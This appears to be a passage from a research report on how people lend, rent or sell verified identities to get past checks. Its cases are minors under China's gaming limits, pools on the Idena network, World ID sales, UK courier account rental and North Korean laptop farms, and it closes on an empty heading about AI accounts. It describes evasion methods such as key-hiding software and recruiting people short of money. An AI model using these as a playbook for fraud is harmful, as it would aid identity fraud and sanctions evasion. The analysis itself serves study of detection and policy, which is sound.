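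The comparison with adults removes the effect of many other changes in those years, including a general change in taste for games. But the survey has fewer than 1,000 people of this age in each round, and when Wang included those who weren't in high school, the fall in the share who played was small and statistically insignificant. Teenagers may also have been less willing to admit to playing once it was restricted, which would make the rule look more effective than it was. The rule may have affected adults too. *Digital Distractions with Peer Influence* (Barwick, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied students at a Chinese university after the 2019 rule and found that those with more underage friends cut their use of apps. If 18-year-olds play less because their younger friends are offline, comparing minors with them understates the rule's effect.

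*Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, a separate paper by Wang on iPhone apps, finds that gaming fell while social media and e-books gained. This is evidence that children shifted to other apps. If they did, the estimate overstates the fall in games, because the paper measures the change in games against the change in other apps and so counts the shift twice. The download and revenue figures are also a data company's estimates.

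In December 2021 Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents*, surveyed schoolchildren and picked out the 430 who had played for at least two hours a day before the new limit. About 85% said they had complied. Sixty-two (14%) had used a family member's identity and 11 (3%) had rented an account. More than half had turned to short videos, and 23% to games without a limit.

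The evaders had played more than the others before the rule, averaging 265 minutes a day compared with about 201. So the people with the strongest demand were the most likely to borrow an identity, and most of them got it from a relative instead of a market. Some companies were already checking faces at login and during play. A parent at home can pass such a check in a few seconds, while a stranger who has rented out an account may not be available.

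These shares are probably too low. The researchers recruited participants through teachers, who presented the survey in class and to parents, so children may have hesitated to report breaking the rules. Wang cites reports from parents and students that about a third of minors had used a parent's account.

Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025) extended their analysis to everyone in their survey after criticism that they had looked only at heavy players. *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* reports that 93.6% of 2,715 young people said they complied and that average play fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day. That is still about five hours a week, and the rule allows only three hours of online play in an ordinary week. The researchers note that some of the time may have gone on offline games, which the rule doesn't cover. If offline games don't explain the excess,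 many of those who said they complied did not.

*Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) followed 459 rural adolescents for a year. Weekly play fell from 3.5 to 2.6 hours among those who scored as addicted and from 2.7 to 2.4 hours among the rest. This is weaker evidence that the limit reduced play than it seems, because the first questionnaire went out in September 2021, when the limit was already in force, and the study had no group that the rule didn't cover. Play in the addicted group might also have fallen anyway, since people chosen for unusually high scores tend to score lower the next time.

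A government-run industry committee declared in 2022 that gaming addiction among minors had been "basically resolved", since more than 75% of young players now played for less than three hours a week, according to The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022). The share had already been about 68% the year before. Companies' own reports that minors play less can also mislead, because every child who switches to a parent's account disappears from the figures for minors.

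### Were borrowed accounts the cause?

Zendle and colleagues suggest borrowed adult accounts as one reason why heavy play did not fall, but they did not show it. If several people shared an account, its hours would rise without anyone playing more. Playing time per account did rise, while new installations fell from 1.40 billion to 1.30 billion. This is consistent with account sharing, but equally consistent with adults playing slightly more, as they seem to have done in other countries. The researchers say separating these explanations was beyond the scope of their paper.

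The surveys show that children borrowed accounts, at least under the 2021 rule, but not that borrowing cancelled the rule's effect. If about 85% of heavy young players complied, or even two-thirds, total play by minors should still have fallen, as Wang finds it did. The large number of adults in the Unity data is a simpler explanation for the null result.

### Which rules have the best evidence

The evidence of an effect is strongest for limits that a service enforces through real-name accounts at every login. There is reasonably good evidence that China's 2021 rule reduced gaming among high-school students. The size of the reduction is much less certain because it is based on teenagers' own reports, and the rule did not clearly change the heaviest players' behaviour. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. South Korea barred children under 16 from online games after midnight for ten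 years, and Yang and colleagues cite a study in which internet use fell only in the first two years.

SIM registration has been tried for much longer, with weaker results, probably in part because customers are checked only once, when they register the line. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a review of ways to keep minors away from adult content, similarly notes that having an adult pass an age check for a child works best when the service checks once or rarely. The people evading the checks also differ. A child who reaches the limit can watch videos instead, and the person most likely to lend an identity is a parent, who may well support the limit. An extortionist has no such substitute and can pay a stranger who doesn't care about the rule. The Chinese results therefore probably overstate what the same kind of check would achieve against people who earn money by getting past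 it.

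## Operating records: crypto identity systems and delivery apps

The children who borrowed their parents' accounts wanted to play games. Some crypto identity systems and all delivery apps let people earn money through a verified account, so controlling other people's accounts can be a business. These systems' own records show how the people who run such businesses respond when checks become more frequent.

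### Idena's live tests

Idena, a cryptocurrency network launched in August 2019, was designed to give every person one account, one vote and an equal reward. It required no documents. Every one to three weeks, all participants had to log in at the same time and solve six puzzles in two minutes. Each puzzle showed a set of photos in two orders, only one of which formed a story that made sense to a human. An account gained full status after four sessions. Because everyone took the test at once, one person could not easily keep several accounts going.

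Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, studied Idena from its launch to May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of the network and Berman holds its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failures. They found that bots failed to create fake accounts in this period. Unusually quick people could keep two accounts, or very rarely three, though this estimate is based on anecdotes.

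Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It paid participants in its own token and locked 20% of each reward inside the account. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw the locked tokens, but doing so destroyed the account. A seller who kept a copy of the key could take the buyer's money and then withdraw the tokens, destroying the account the buyer had paid for. This risk gave people a financial reason not to trade accounts, as did the non-transferable credentials that cryptographers had designed. A buyer would also have needed someone to pass the next session.

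### Hiring people instead of buying accounts

Operators got around both obstacles by hiring people to take the tests. Bryan Ford's *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) had warned that an attacker could use gig-work websites to hire as many people as needed for Idena's sessions. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who were paid in local currency to take the tests or find others to take them.

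Some operators gave participants a modified version of Idena's software that hid the secret key. The notes for one version include a change to "remove dangerous buttons". Participants who never saw the key could not take the locked tokens, so the safeguard against sales did not protect them or hinder the operator. Other participants could see the key but did not know what it was for. Ohlhaver and colleagues call both groups puppets and the operators puppeteers.

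Nobody recorded what operators paid, but the profits could be large. Between January 2020 and May 2022, an account earned between $1.60 and $98 per session, with a median of $14. The researchers put median wages at about $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, where operators confirmed that they paid people. If a session took half an hour and operators paid those wages, each participant would have received about $0.36 in Indonesia or $1.09 in Russia. Even in Russia, the operator would have kept almost $13 of the median reward, before the cost of servers. Some participants may have received nothing. An Egyptian operator shared a video of children taking part, and the researchers could not tell whether anyone had paid them or they thought it was a game.

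### Tracing accounts to their operators

At first the pools were hard to count, because operators ran a separate server for each account, which made the accounts look independent. The best clue was that groups of accounts sent their rewards to the same wallet at the same moment, which suggested that one program held all their keys. The tokens then went to exchanges and never came back to the participants.

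In March 2021 Idena began to let accounts join a pool openly, which made membership public. A pool's operator could now run one server for all its members without their keys, so the researchers could treat signs that an operator still held those keys as suspicious.

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. In every pool, accounts joined or closed at the same time or in quick succession. With few exceptions, members also handed over rewards they had earned before joining, when the operator had not yet done anything for them. Transfers between pools linked some of them, leaving 23 separate entities.

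In May 2022 these 23 entities controlled about 40% of Idena's accounts and about 48% of its rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards. The true total may be higher, because the researchers did not examine 84 medium-sized pools that held another 21.5% of accounts.

There is strong evidence that operators held the keys, but weaker evidence that participants did not understand the arrangement. Some people may have wanted an operator to look after their key, just as many people leave their crypto with an exchange. The researchers think this unlikely because they found no advertisements for this service and no complaints from customers. But a participant recruited in person and paid in cash might not have known where to complain. Operators with about 14% of all accounts did confirm that they paid people to take the tests.

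This is close to a pure case of identity rental, however much the participants understood. Real people attended the sessions and passed, so bots and forged documents cannot explain it. The check worked as designed, but someone else controlled the accounts. A cryptographic proof of complete knowledge would not have exposed the operators either, because they had unrestricted use of the keys.

### What Idena tried

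In December 2020 Idena began displaying watermarks during the tests, partly to alert participants who did not know what they were taking part in, but the pools kept growing. Some participants may have been unable to read the watermarks or may have had no reason to care, and operators could easily replace anyone who left. A few participants did learn what their accounts were worth. One operator complained of a theft, but the transaction records suggested that a participant had obtained the key and left with the money.

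Letting pools operate openly made them cheaper to run, because a pool of 500 accounts then needed one server instead of 500. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61% of the network, while independent accounts shrank from 62% to 27%. Pools were already spreading before the change, so the change may not have caused all of this growth.

Idena did protect its voting system by giving each pool a single vote, however many members it had. In May 2022 the larger pools therefore had only 2.4% of the votes, while independent accounts had about 89%.

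The independent participants voted to base Idena's rewards partly on the tokens locked in an account and less on the number of accounts. An Indonesian operation that had grown to more than 1,400 accounts within a year and another large network of unknown origin both closed after a round of rule changes. Ohlhaver and colleagues say that the new system shifted incentives away from puppeteering, though it brought other problems. The token's price had also been falling, which would have made paid pools less profitable under any rules. If the new rules were responsible, Idena reduced rental by making each extra person less valuable to an operator, without much change to its test of whether the person was real.

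### Selling an iris-verified identity

World, formerly Worldcoin, is a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. It scans people's irises with a device called an Orb and gives each person a single World ID, which is stored on a phone. It has also given tokens to people who sign up. Originally the scan was the only biometric check, so people could sell a World ID and never deal with the buyer again.

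In 2023 a Chinese news outlet reported that people in China were buying iris data from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30, according to Gizmodo. World replied that the sellers were sending verified World IDs to an app controlled by someone else, not passing on iris scans. In Singapore a migrant worker said agents paid workers about $45 on average for control of an account and its tokens (The Straits Times' *Queues spotted in S’pore as people get their eyes scanned for cryptocurrency*). That figure is probably in Singapore dollars, in which case it would be about US$34.

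$30 is more than 100 times the price of an American phone code but less than a tenth of the average asking price for an account that has passed a full identity check. The evidence for the $30 and $45 figures is thin, since one comes from a secondhand report and the other from a single worker. They also measure different things, since $30 is what a buyer paid and $45 is what a lender received.

The agents in Singapore may not have needed a buyer for the World ID, because they could often have made a profit from the sign-up tokens alone. A Straits Times reporter who opened an account was offered tokens worth about US$150, though migrant workers said they had been offered less than $100 worth. In Berlin, organised groups paid refugees and homeless people to have their eyes scanned and kept the tokens. One group may have collected nearly $700,000 worth in two months, according to DL News. In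 November 2025, a Thai regulator described a similar scheme, according to Biometric Update. Much of this trade is therefore evidence of demand for sign-up rewards and provides very little evidence of demand for verified identities.

### Matching the face later

World first responded to the sales by making bought identities less useful. In December 2023 it introduced a higher level of verification that added a selfie to the iris scan, and a way for users to reset their World ID by returning to an Orb (Biometric Update's *Worldcoin adds face biometrics, major consumer platforms in digital ID upgrade*). A seller can use a reset to take the identity back after the sale, which is the same risk that Idena's locked tokens create for buyers.

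In September 2024 World began testing Face Auth, which it described as a defence against sales and thefts (Haig, *Worldcoin Pilots ‘Face Auth’ Account Verification To Prevent Fraud*). Face Auth compares a new selfie with the image the Orb took at enrolment. The whole comparison takes place on the user's phone, according to a press release in The Manila Times (2024). This keeps the images private, but World then has to trust a device that the user controls. Ohlhaver and colleagues quote World's admission, in its white paper, that it cannot be certain the phone is running the right code or receiving genuine images from the camera.

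Face matching should reduce the value of an identity that someone buys for later use. It doesn't stop an agent from paying a person to enrol and taking the tokens, because the agent doesn't need the identity again. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World upgraded World ID in April 2026 and made the software open so that any app could use it. The same month, the crypto investigator ZachXBT alleged that there was still a black market for verified accounts (Basu, *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water*, 2026). We can't tell from the allegation whether face matching had made that market smaller.

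### Renting a courier's account

On a delivery app, a verified account gives its user access to paid work. Couriers for Britain's main apps, Deliveroo, Uber Eats and Just Eat, may send a substitute. Until 2024 the account holder was responsible for checking that the substitute had the right to work in the UK, so an app could find a stranger using an account and have no reason to suspect a problem. In November 2023 the immigration minister, Robert Jenrick, told the three companies in a letter that their business models allowed "unchecked account sharing", according to Grocery Gazette (2024).

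Renting an account is most valuable to people who cannot get one of their own. Asylum seekers in the UK, for example, are not normally allowed to work while the government considers their claims. In June 2025 The Sun found account holders charging as little as £40 a week, and claimed that some asylum seekers were earning up to £1,000 a week, according to the BBC's *Food delivery apps to tighten checks to stop illegal workers*. The lowest rent would be 4% of the highest earnings, so most renters probably paid a larger share.

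Even the lowest rent would bring a lender £2,080 a year, far more than the single payment for a World ID. The gap makes sense because a courier's account produces income every week. A renter can also pay out of those earnings, while the buyer of a World ID has to pay before using it.

### From unchecked substitutes to daily selfies

In 2024 the three companies agreed to check substitutes themselves. Deliveroo was first, with a system that registered substitutes, checked their right to work and verified their identities, according to The Caterer. The apps could then distinguish registered substitutes from other people using someone else's account.

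The new checks led to action on thousands of accounts, but accounts were still easy to rent a year later. The Independent cites a 2025 newspaper report that people on social media offered accounts to migrants "within 10 minutes of asking". After a meeting with ministers, Deliveroo promised daily face checks, and Just Eat said it would switch from monthly to daily checks. Uber Eats promised only to keep investing in tools to detect illegal work, Biometric Update reports.

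In July 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, agreed to give delivery companies the locations of hotels where it was housing asylum seekers, so that the companies could look for suspicious patterns of use. Personnel Today reports that the companies had already removed thousands of couriers through identity and right-to-work checks. Location data can reveal a rented account even when the lender is willing to take every selfie. But honest couriers may live near these hotels or deliver to them, so an account's location alone is poor evidence that it is rented.

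The number of closures is hard to interpret without knowing how many accounts people were renting, and some renters may have found another lender the next day.

Official arrest figures are inconclusive. Business Quarter's *Delivery firms face expanded employment compliance scrutiny* (2026) reports that immigration officers made 635 visits and 635 arrests across warehousing, distribution and delivery in the six months to June 2026. Visits had risen by 147% from the same period a year earlier and arrests by 70%, so arrests per visit fell from about 1.45 to 1. That could mean that fewer people were working illegally, or that officers had started visiting places where arrests were less likely. The figures cover far more than food delivery, and an arrest does not establish that someone was working illegally or renting an account.

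The companies have faced greater legal risk since 1 October 2026, when a new law extended right-to-work rules to many workers who are not ordinary employees. Penalties are up to £45,000 per worker for a first breach and £60,000 for repeated ones. A company can protect itself by carrying out the required checks and keeping evidence of them. According to the law firm Howes Percival, businesses can now be liable even if they have no direct contract with the worker, including in substitution arrangements. The rules do not automatically cover agreements made before October, and it is too early to know how they have affected account rental.

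These reports show only part of how account rental adapted. Once the apps checked substitutes, a renter without the right to work could no longer work as an approved substitute and had to pass as the account holder. Daily face checks then meant the lender had to help far more often. Some lenders probably stopped, while others may have charged more or stayed available to take the selfies. Neither the companies nor the Home Office appears to have published figures on how many did each.

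### One check or many

| System | Check | How control passed to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| World ID at first | One iris scan | Outright sale, reportedly from $30 |
| World ID with Face Auth | Iris scan, then selfies when the ID is used | Alleged sales in 2026, amount unknown |
| Idena, 2019–22 | A live test every one to three weeks | Operators paid people to keep taking the tests |
| UK delivery apps, mid-2025 | Enrolment checks on holders and registered substitutes, with monthly selfies at Just Eat | Rental, reportedly from £40 a week |

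A repeat check adds the lender's time to the cost of renting, as in the cost model, and the lender may leave or demand more. Repeat checks did not end the trade on Idena, where each session took only half an hour of someone's time and earned the operator a typical reward of $14, so it was well worth continuing to pay people.

Idena's repeat checks differed from the face checks that delivery apps use. Its puzzles showed that some human was present but not that it was the same human as last time, so if a participant left, the operator could have someone else take the next test. A face check ties each account to one particular lender, whom the operator cannot replace without losing the account. Idena's record therefore probably understates how much trouble regular face checks would cause for someone running hundreds of accounts.

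Idena relied on everyone taking its test at the same time to stop people from holding several accounts, so it had to announce sessions in advance. The notice also gave operators time to gather their participants. A face check can come without warning, because comparing faces should reveal one person posing as several. A lender who is asleep or at another job will miss some of these checks.

A lender who is always available can defeat a check that only confirms the right face is present. If the lender charged an extra £2 a day for this, the lowest reported rent would rise from £40 to £54 a week. A courier earning several hundred pounds a week could still afford that, so daily checks may do more to deter lenders who dislike the interruption than to deter renters. *Clear Human Web* treats Idena as a warning and accordingly claims only that its own design makes lenders give something up. Each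 person gets a limited number of identities on a site in a given period, and renting one out uses up part of that allowance.

### What repeat checks cost honest users

Each additional check is another chance to reject an honest user. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 1% of genuine selfies and a courier works 250 days a year. If errors are independent, the courier has a 92% chance of at least one wrongful rejection a year with daily checks, compared with 11% with monthly ones. In practice, a poor camera or bad lighting will cause the same people to fail repeatedly, so wrongful rejections will be concentrated among fewer couriers.

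One product in the controlled tests rejected people with darker skin more often, and a courier who fails a check may lose a day's pay. Uber Eats has settled a driver's claim that its facial recognition was discriminatory, according to Personnel Today. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) reports that the draft code for the new right-to-work rules requires employers to give people a reasonable opportunity to prove their identity when the software can't match their face. But the £45,000 penalty for letting the wrong person work gives companies a strong reason to tolerate wrongly rejecting some couriers.

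Couriers also have to give up personal data, often without learning how the company uses it. Privacy International's *Time to deliver answers*, an open letter backed by 12 organisations, calls on delivery companies to publish a register of the algorithms they use to manage workers and to explain each automated decision. Idena's honest participants gave up no biometric data, but they had to be online at a fixed time. During the study period, sessions began at 13:30 UTC, which is 8:30 p.m. in Jakarta and 5:30 a.m. in California in winter. Anyone who missed several sessions in a row could lose the account and its locked tokens.

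Wrongful rejections also make it harder to act on a failed check. Suppose an app has 100,000 couriers, 2% of whom use rented accounts. If the lenders are on call and pass 90% of their daily checks, 200 rented accounts will fail on a given day. If the check wrongly rejects 1% of honest couriers, 980 of them will fail too. An app that closed every account after one failure would close almost five honest couriers' accounts for each rented one.

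Waiting for two failures in a row would change this ratio. If errors were independent, about 20 rented accounts and 10 honest couriers would fail on two given days, so the app would be right in two cases out of three. But it would miss most of the rented accounts each time, and couriers whose faces the software often fails to recognise would still be over-represented among those wrongly flagged. If lenders passed 99% of their checks, as honest couriers do, failures would not help the app tell lenders from honest couriers. It would have to look at something other than the face, such as where and how the person using the account works.

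## Who lends an identity and why: court records, surveys and interviews

When face checks are frequent, a renter depends on the lender to keep showing up for them. The most detailed records of lenders who did this for years come from American prosecutions over North Korean remote workers. Surveys cover a much larger group, people who might let someone else use their bank account, but they record only what respondents say they would do.

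### Remote jobs under American names

North Korea places thousands of IT workers in remote jobs abroad to get around sanctions and earn money for its government. To get a job at an American company, a worker needs a name that will pass the employer's checks and an American address where the employer can send a laptop. The worker can use a stolen name, but usually needs a willing resident at the address to keep the laptop running and let the worker control it from abroad. Investigators call a home used this way a "laptop farm". They call anyone who helps the workers a "facilitator", though only some facilitators lend their own identities.

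Christina Chapman of Arizona ran a laptop farm for North Korean workers who mostly used other people's names. According to SecurityWeek's *US Targets North Korea's Illicit Funds*, she ran it from October 2020 to October 2023. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million. Agents searched her home in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison and ordered her to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged the North Koreans, according to Fortune (2025). Her fee was about 1% of the scheme's revenue.

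Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, who were sentenced in April 2026 to 108 and 92 months in prison, also relied on theft. Their group used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Six American facilitators shared nearly $700,000. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian broker who sold stolen identities to fraudulent remote IT workers, was sentenced to 60 months. He managed as many as 871 "proxy identities", according to the department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*.

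Alexander Travis, Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay, by contrast, lent their own identities, and all three pleaded guilty in November 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* describes how overseas workers contacted them and used their names to write false résumés and to open bank accounts for collecting the salaries. The three men kept the employers' laptops at home and helped the workers pass vetting. Travis, a serving soldier at the time, and Salazar also took drug tests for the workers.

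Minh Vong, a nail salon employee in Maryland, "essentially rented out" his identity, as Fortune put it. In March 2023 he attended an online interview with the head of a Virginia company and held up his own driving licence and US passport. The company hired him to work on a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration, and someone in China did the work. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* says that at least 13 companies employed him in this way between 2021 and 2024. His face and documents were genuine, but his résumé claimed a degree and 16 years of experience he didn't have.

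In the most recent case, John Kurrle, a Virginia man with a top secret security clearance, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to letting foreigners apply for jobs under both his own name and a third person's. They received nine job offers, according to Potomac Local News' *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme* (2026). It is unclear whether the third person had agreed.

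The table compares the four lenders who have been sentenced with three people who handled stolen identities. The figures for Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*.

| Person | Identities used | Period | Person's pay | Money from employers | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
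| Chapman | 68 stolen | 2020–23 | $176,850 | $17 million | 102 months in prison |
| Prince | False and stolen | 2020–24 | $89,000 | $943,069, with others | 18 months in prison |
| Knoot | One stolen | 2022–23 | $15,100 | $250,000 | 18 months in prison |
| Travis | His own | 2019–22 | $51,397 | $193,265 | 12 months in prison |
| Salazar | His own | 2020–22 | $4,500 | $409,876 | Three years' probation |
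| Phagnasay | His own | 2019–21 | $3,450 | $681,926 | Three years' probation |
| Vong | His own | 2021–24 | Unknown | $970,000 | 15 months in prison |

A lent identity seems to get workers into more companies, and bring in more pay, than a stolen one. Each of the 68 stolen identities in Chapman's case got workers into an average of 4.5 American companies, compared with eight for Travis's lent identity, ten for Phagnasay's and at least 13 for Vong's. Employers paid an average of about $564,000 in the name of each of the four lenders, compared with about $250,000 for each identity in Chapman's case. A lender can appear on camera and give fingerprints, which the victim of a theft won't do. But prosecutors probably prefer cases that involve a lot of money, so these four may have been unusually productive.

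### What the lenders earned and what they risked

Travis received about 27% of the salaries paid in his name, Salazar about 1% and Phagnasay 0.5%. These are minimum figures, and the Justice Department has not explained why Travis's share was so much larger. Drug tests can't explain the difference, because both Travis and Salazar took them. Over the whole period, Travis made about $1,350 a month and Salazar about $180. Salazar's pay was similar to the lowest reported rent for a British courier's account. Together the three men received less than 5% of what the employers paid.

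The penalties were much larger than the fees. The judge ordered each man to forfeit everything the workers had earned in his name, according to The Record's *US soldier sentenced for helping North Korean IT workers*. Salazar and Phagnasay were also fined $2,000 each, CyberScoop reports. In total, Phagnasay owes almost 200 times what he was paid.

In the cost model, if the penalty cost Phagnasay about $684,000, a fee of $3,450 was worth accepting only if the chance of that penalty was below about one in 200, even if lending had no other downside for him. He may have believed the chance was that low, or he may never have thought about it. If he can't pay the full amount ordered, he stands to lose less than that. If a court could never collect more than $20,000 from him, the fee would have been worth accepting at a chance of up to about one in six, leaving aside the criminal record and the probation.

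Lenders may also have tax problems. The IRS says much of the income in the Chapman scheme was falsely reported to the tax and social security authorities under the names of people whose identities had been "stolen or borrowed". A lender could therefore appear to have earned several salaries while receiving only a small part of the money.

These lenders knew they were deceiving employers. Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay knew the workers were outside the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions to Combat Illicit North Korean Government Revenue*, and Vong knew his contact was in China, near the North Korean border. It is less clear whether they knew who they were working for. A lender who thinks he is helping a foreign programmer get around a hiring rule will expect a smaller penalty than one who knows he is helping a sanctioned government.

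### Recruitment, money trouble and threats

Recruiters encourage that misunderstanding. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes workers who claim to be Chinese or other East Asian nationals needing a temporary presence in the United States, or Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. They advertise on ordinary job boards, often for small freelance tasks such as attending an interview for someone or keeping a laptop at home. Some support their stories with invented companies and official-looking documents. According to research by Flare and IBM cited in The Record, recruiters also find collaborators on LinkedIn and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

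Money trouble makes people easier to recruit. The FBI says that North Korean workers have discussed where online to find Americans under financial stress, and have looked for people likely to comply without asking questions. They also want identities that give them particular kinds of access, such as to jobs that require a security clearance, and they approach serving members of the military to host laptops. Travis and Kurrle fit those descriptions, though two cases don't show how common such lenders are.

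Lenders can find it harder to leave than to join. The FBI reports that workers have threatened violence to make Americans continue. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, adds that they have hired people in the United States to go to laptop hosts' homes and intimidate them. People who agreed for the money may therefore stay out of fear. The cost model leaves this out because, in it, lenders can choose afresh each time whether to lend. Lenders who are afraid to leave may also hesitate to go to the police, because they would have to admit a crime.

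The FBI says that workers are hiring more facilitators because employers have become better at detecting them and police have disrupted their operations. This shift is what we would expect if better checks made stolen identities harder to use. But the FBI's term "facilitators" includes people who host a laptop or appear on camera to verify somebody else's identity, as well as those who lend their own. Its statement is therefore good evidence that more Americans are being paid to help, but weaker evidence that more are lending their identities.

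### What exposed these arrangements

Most of these arrangements lasted two to four years. FBI searches ended Knoot's work in August 2023 and Chapman's in October 2023, and searches at eight locations in October 2024 came at the end of the Wangs' scheme. The Justice Department didn't explain in its announcements what led agents to those addresses or how they found the four lenders, so the announcements don't show whether an employer's identity check ever caught a lender.

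A laptop farm is easier to find than a person who lends a name, because it has an address and a lot of equipment. The FBI says that workers now keep fewer laptops at each farm and use more farms, so that one raid does less damage. Agents took more than 90 laptops from Chapman's home alone, but in September 2026 they seized 187 laptops and other devices from more than 40 homes in Texas, or fewer than five per home. Using more farms also means recruiting more people, each of whom could make a mistake or talk to the police.

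### Phone numbers that need no lender

A seller of phone numbers can avoid most of this recruitment. In October 2025 police broke up a network that rented out numbers from more than 80 countries for opening fake accounts. It used SIM boxes, which are much like the SIM farms that Britain has banned. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports that authorities from Austria, Estonia and Latvia, with help from Finland and Europol, the EU's police agency, arrested seven suspects and searched 26 places. They seized 1,200 SIM boxes and 40,000 SIM cards. Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation* reports that five of the suspects were Latvians.

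Eurojust says the network set up close to 50 million fake accounts. That would be 1,250 for each seized card, but the operators had probably used and discarded many other cards, so the true number per card is likely lower. Investigators linked the network to about 3,200 frauds in Austria and Latvia, roughly one for every 15,600 accounts, so they can't have traced most of what the accounts did.

In a separate case, Vilnius police's *Vilnius Criminal Police Operation Strikes SIM Box Network* describes suspects who allegedly travelled around Europe buying large quantities of SIM cards from different operators. Here too, high volume led to detection, when police noticed unusually heavy prepaid traffic around certain phone masts and traced it to three main sites. Neither case required thousands of people to lend their identities, so the 50 million accounts are very weak evidence of how many people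 would agree to do so.

### Who says they would lend a bank account

The clearest survey question comes from a poll of about 1,000 adults for the Irish banks' trade body (BPFI, 2024). It asked how likely they were to consider letting someone transfer money through their bank account in return for a portion of it. Some 9% answered likely or very likely, and 86% answered unlikely or very unlikely. Among those aged 18 to 24, 34% would consider it.

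That youngest group had only 112 people, so the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Even at the bottom of that range, a quarter of young adults would consider the offer. Young adults made up 11% of the sample but roughly 40% of those willing.

In Britain, young adults also account for 64% of cases suggesting money mule activity in a national fraud database, according to Credit Connect's *Young adults account for 64% of cases indicating money mule activity*. Banks may watch young customers more closely, which would inflate their share of recorded cases, but that can't affect what people tell a pollster. The agreement between the database and the survey is fairly good evidence that young adults are more willing to lend. They may also have less to lose, since a new account with little money in it is easier to give up.

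Many people don't know that lending an account to move criminal money, known as money muling, is a crime. Cifas (2025), a British fraud prevention service, asked 2,000 adults about ten scenarios and found that a fifth didn't believe money muling was illegal. Money Wellness reports similar figures, apparently from a 2023 Cifas survey, in which 22% thought it might not be illegal and 20% found it acceptable. If those figures are from 2023, public understanding hardly changed between the two surveys.

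*Fraud acceptance hits tipping point* (Cifas, 2026) reports that half of British adults consider first-party fraud reasonable and that 8% say they have committed it. These headline figures are less useful here because first-party fraud means lying about oneself for gain, including falsely claiming that a parcel never arrived. Someone who would do that to a shop might never give a stranger access to a bank account.

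Offers seem to be common. One in five of the 2,000 British adults in an April 2025 poll for Virgin Money said someone had approached them to help launder money. Some respondents may have counted obvious spam, and others may not have recognised a disguised approach.

### Stated willingness and actual lending

These surveys don't measure how many people lend. The Irish question mentioned a payment but no crime, and some respondents may have pictured a favour for a friend. Saying yes to a pollster also has no consequences. If only one in a hundred of the willing 9% went through with it, about one adult in 1,100 would lend. But some people who would accept a real offer won't admit it, and someone short of money may change their mind when the offer comes.

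Lending a bank account also differs from lending a name to a job applicant or a login to an online service. The Irish respondents would have kept a share of every transfer and might have expected to watch the money pass through their accounts. Someone who sells a login has less control and may not know what the user does with it.

There is even less evidence about couriers. Reporters have recorded what account holders charge, but interview studies of couriers who rent accounts, or of the people who rent them out, are hard to find. It is unclear how many of these lenders are in debt, are helping a relative or have stopped delivering. This matters to delivery apps because a lender who depends on the rent has more reason to keep answering daily face checks.

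Unlike the surveys, the court cases show what people did, but they include only those who got caught. Stolen identities far outnumber lent ones in these cases, but that could partly be because theft is easier to discover. A victim may complain when an unexpected tax bill arrives, while a lender has good reason to keep quiet.

The evidence suggests that only a small minority of adults are willing to lend their identity, but that is still enough for a recruiter who needs dozens or hundreds of them. Recruiters can post an innocent-looking job, concentrate on people who are young or short of money, and ignore everyone who refuses.

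### Does punishment deter lenders?

American prosecutors have tried to deter people from lending their identities. In the five months to May 2026, they obtained eight sentences against laptop farmers. But in October 2026 the FBI reported that North Korean workers were using more facilitators than before. Punishment has evidently not cut off the supply of facilitators, though the increase might have been larger without it.

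These sentences could not have deterred most of the known lenders, who had stopped before a judge imposed any of them. Phagnasay's arrangement, for example, ended in 2021, and he was sentenced in March 2026. But prosecutors allege that Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena hosted laptops from 2019 until 2026, which would mean that they continued after Chapman's widely reported sentence. They have not been convicted. If the allegation is true, they may have feared the people they worked for more than the police.

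The chance of punishment also remains hard to estimate. The September 2026 raids reached more than 40 homes in Texas. The Justice Department announced two arrests at about the same time, including that of a Pennsylvania man, but did not say whether either was connected to the raids. More charges may follow, since Knoot was charged a year after his home was searched and sentenced almost two years after that. A potential lender who hears only about the raids could still conclude that most hosts go unpunished.

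If prison sentences were deterring lenders, those who remained should be charging more. The fees in the court records all come from arrangements that began before July 2025, so they can't yet show whether fees have risen.

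## Shared accounts and relays for AI models

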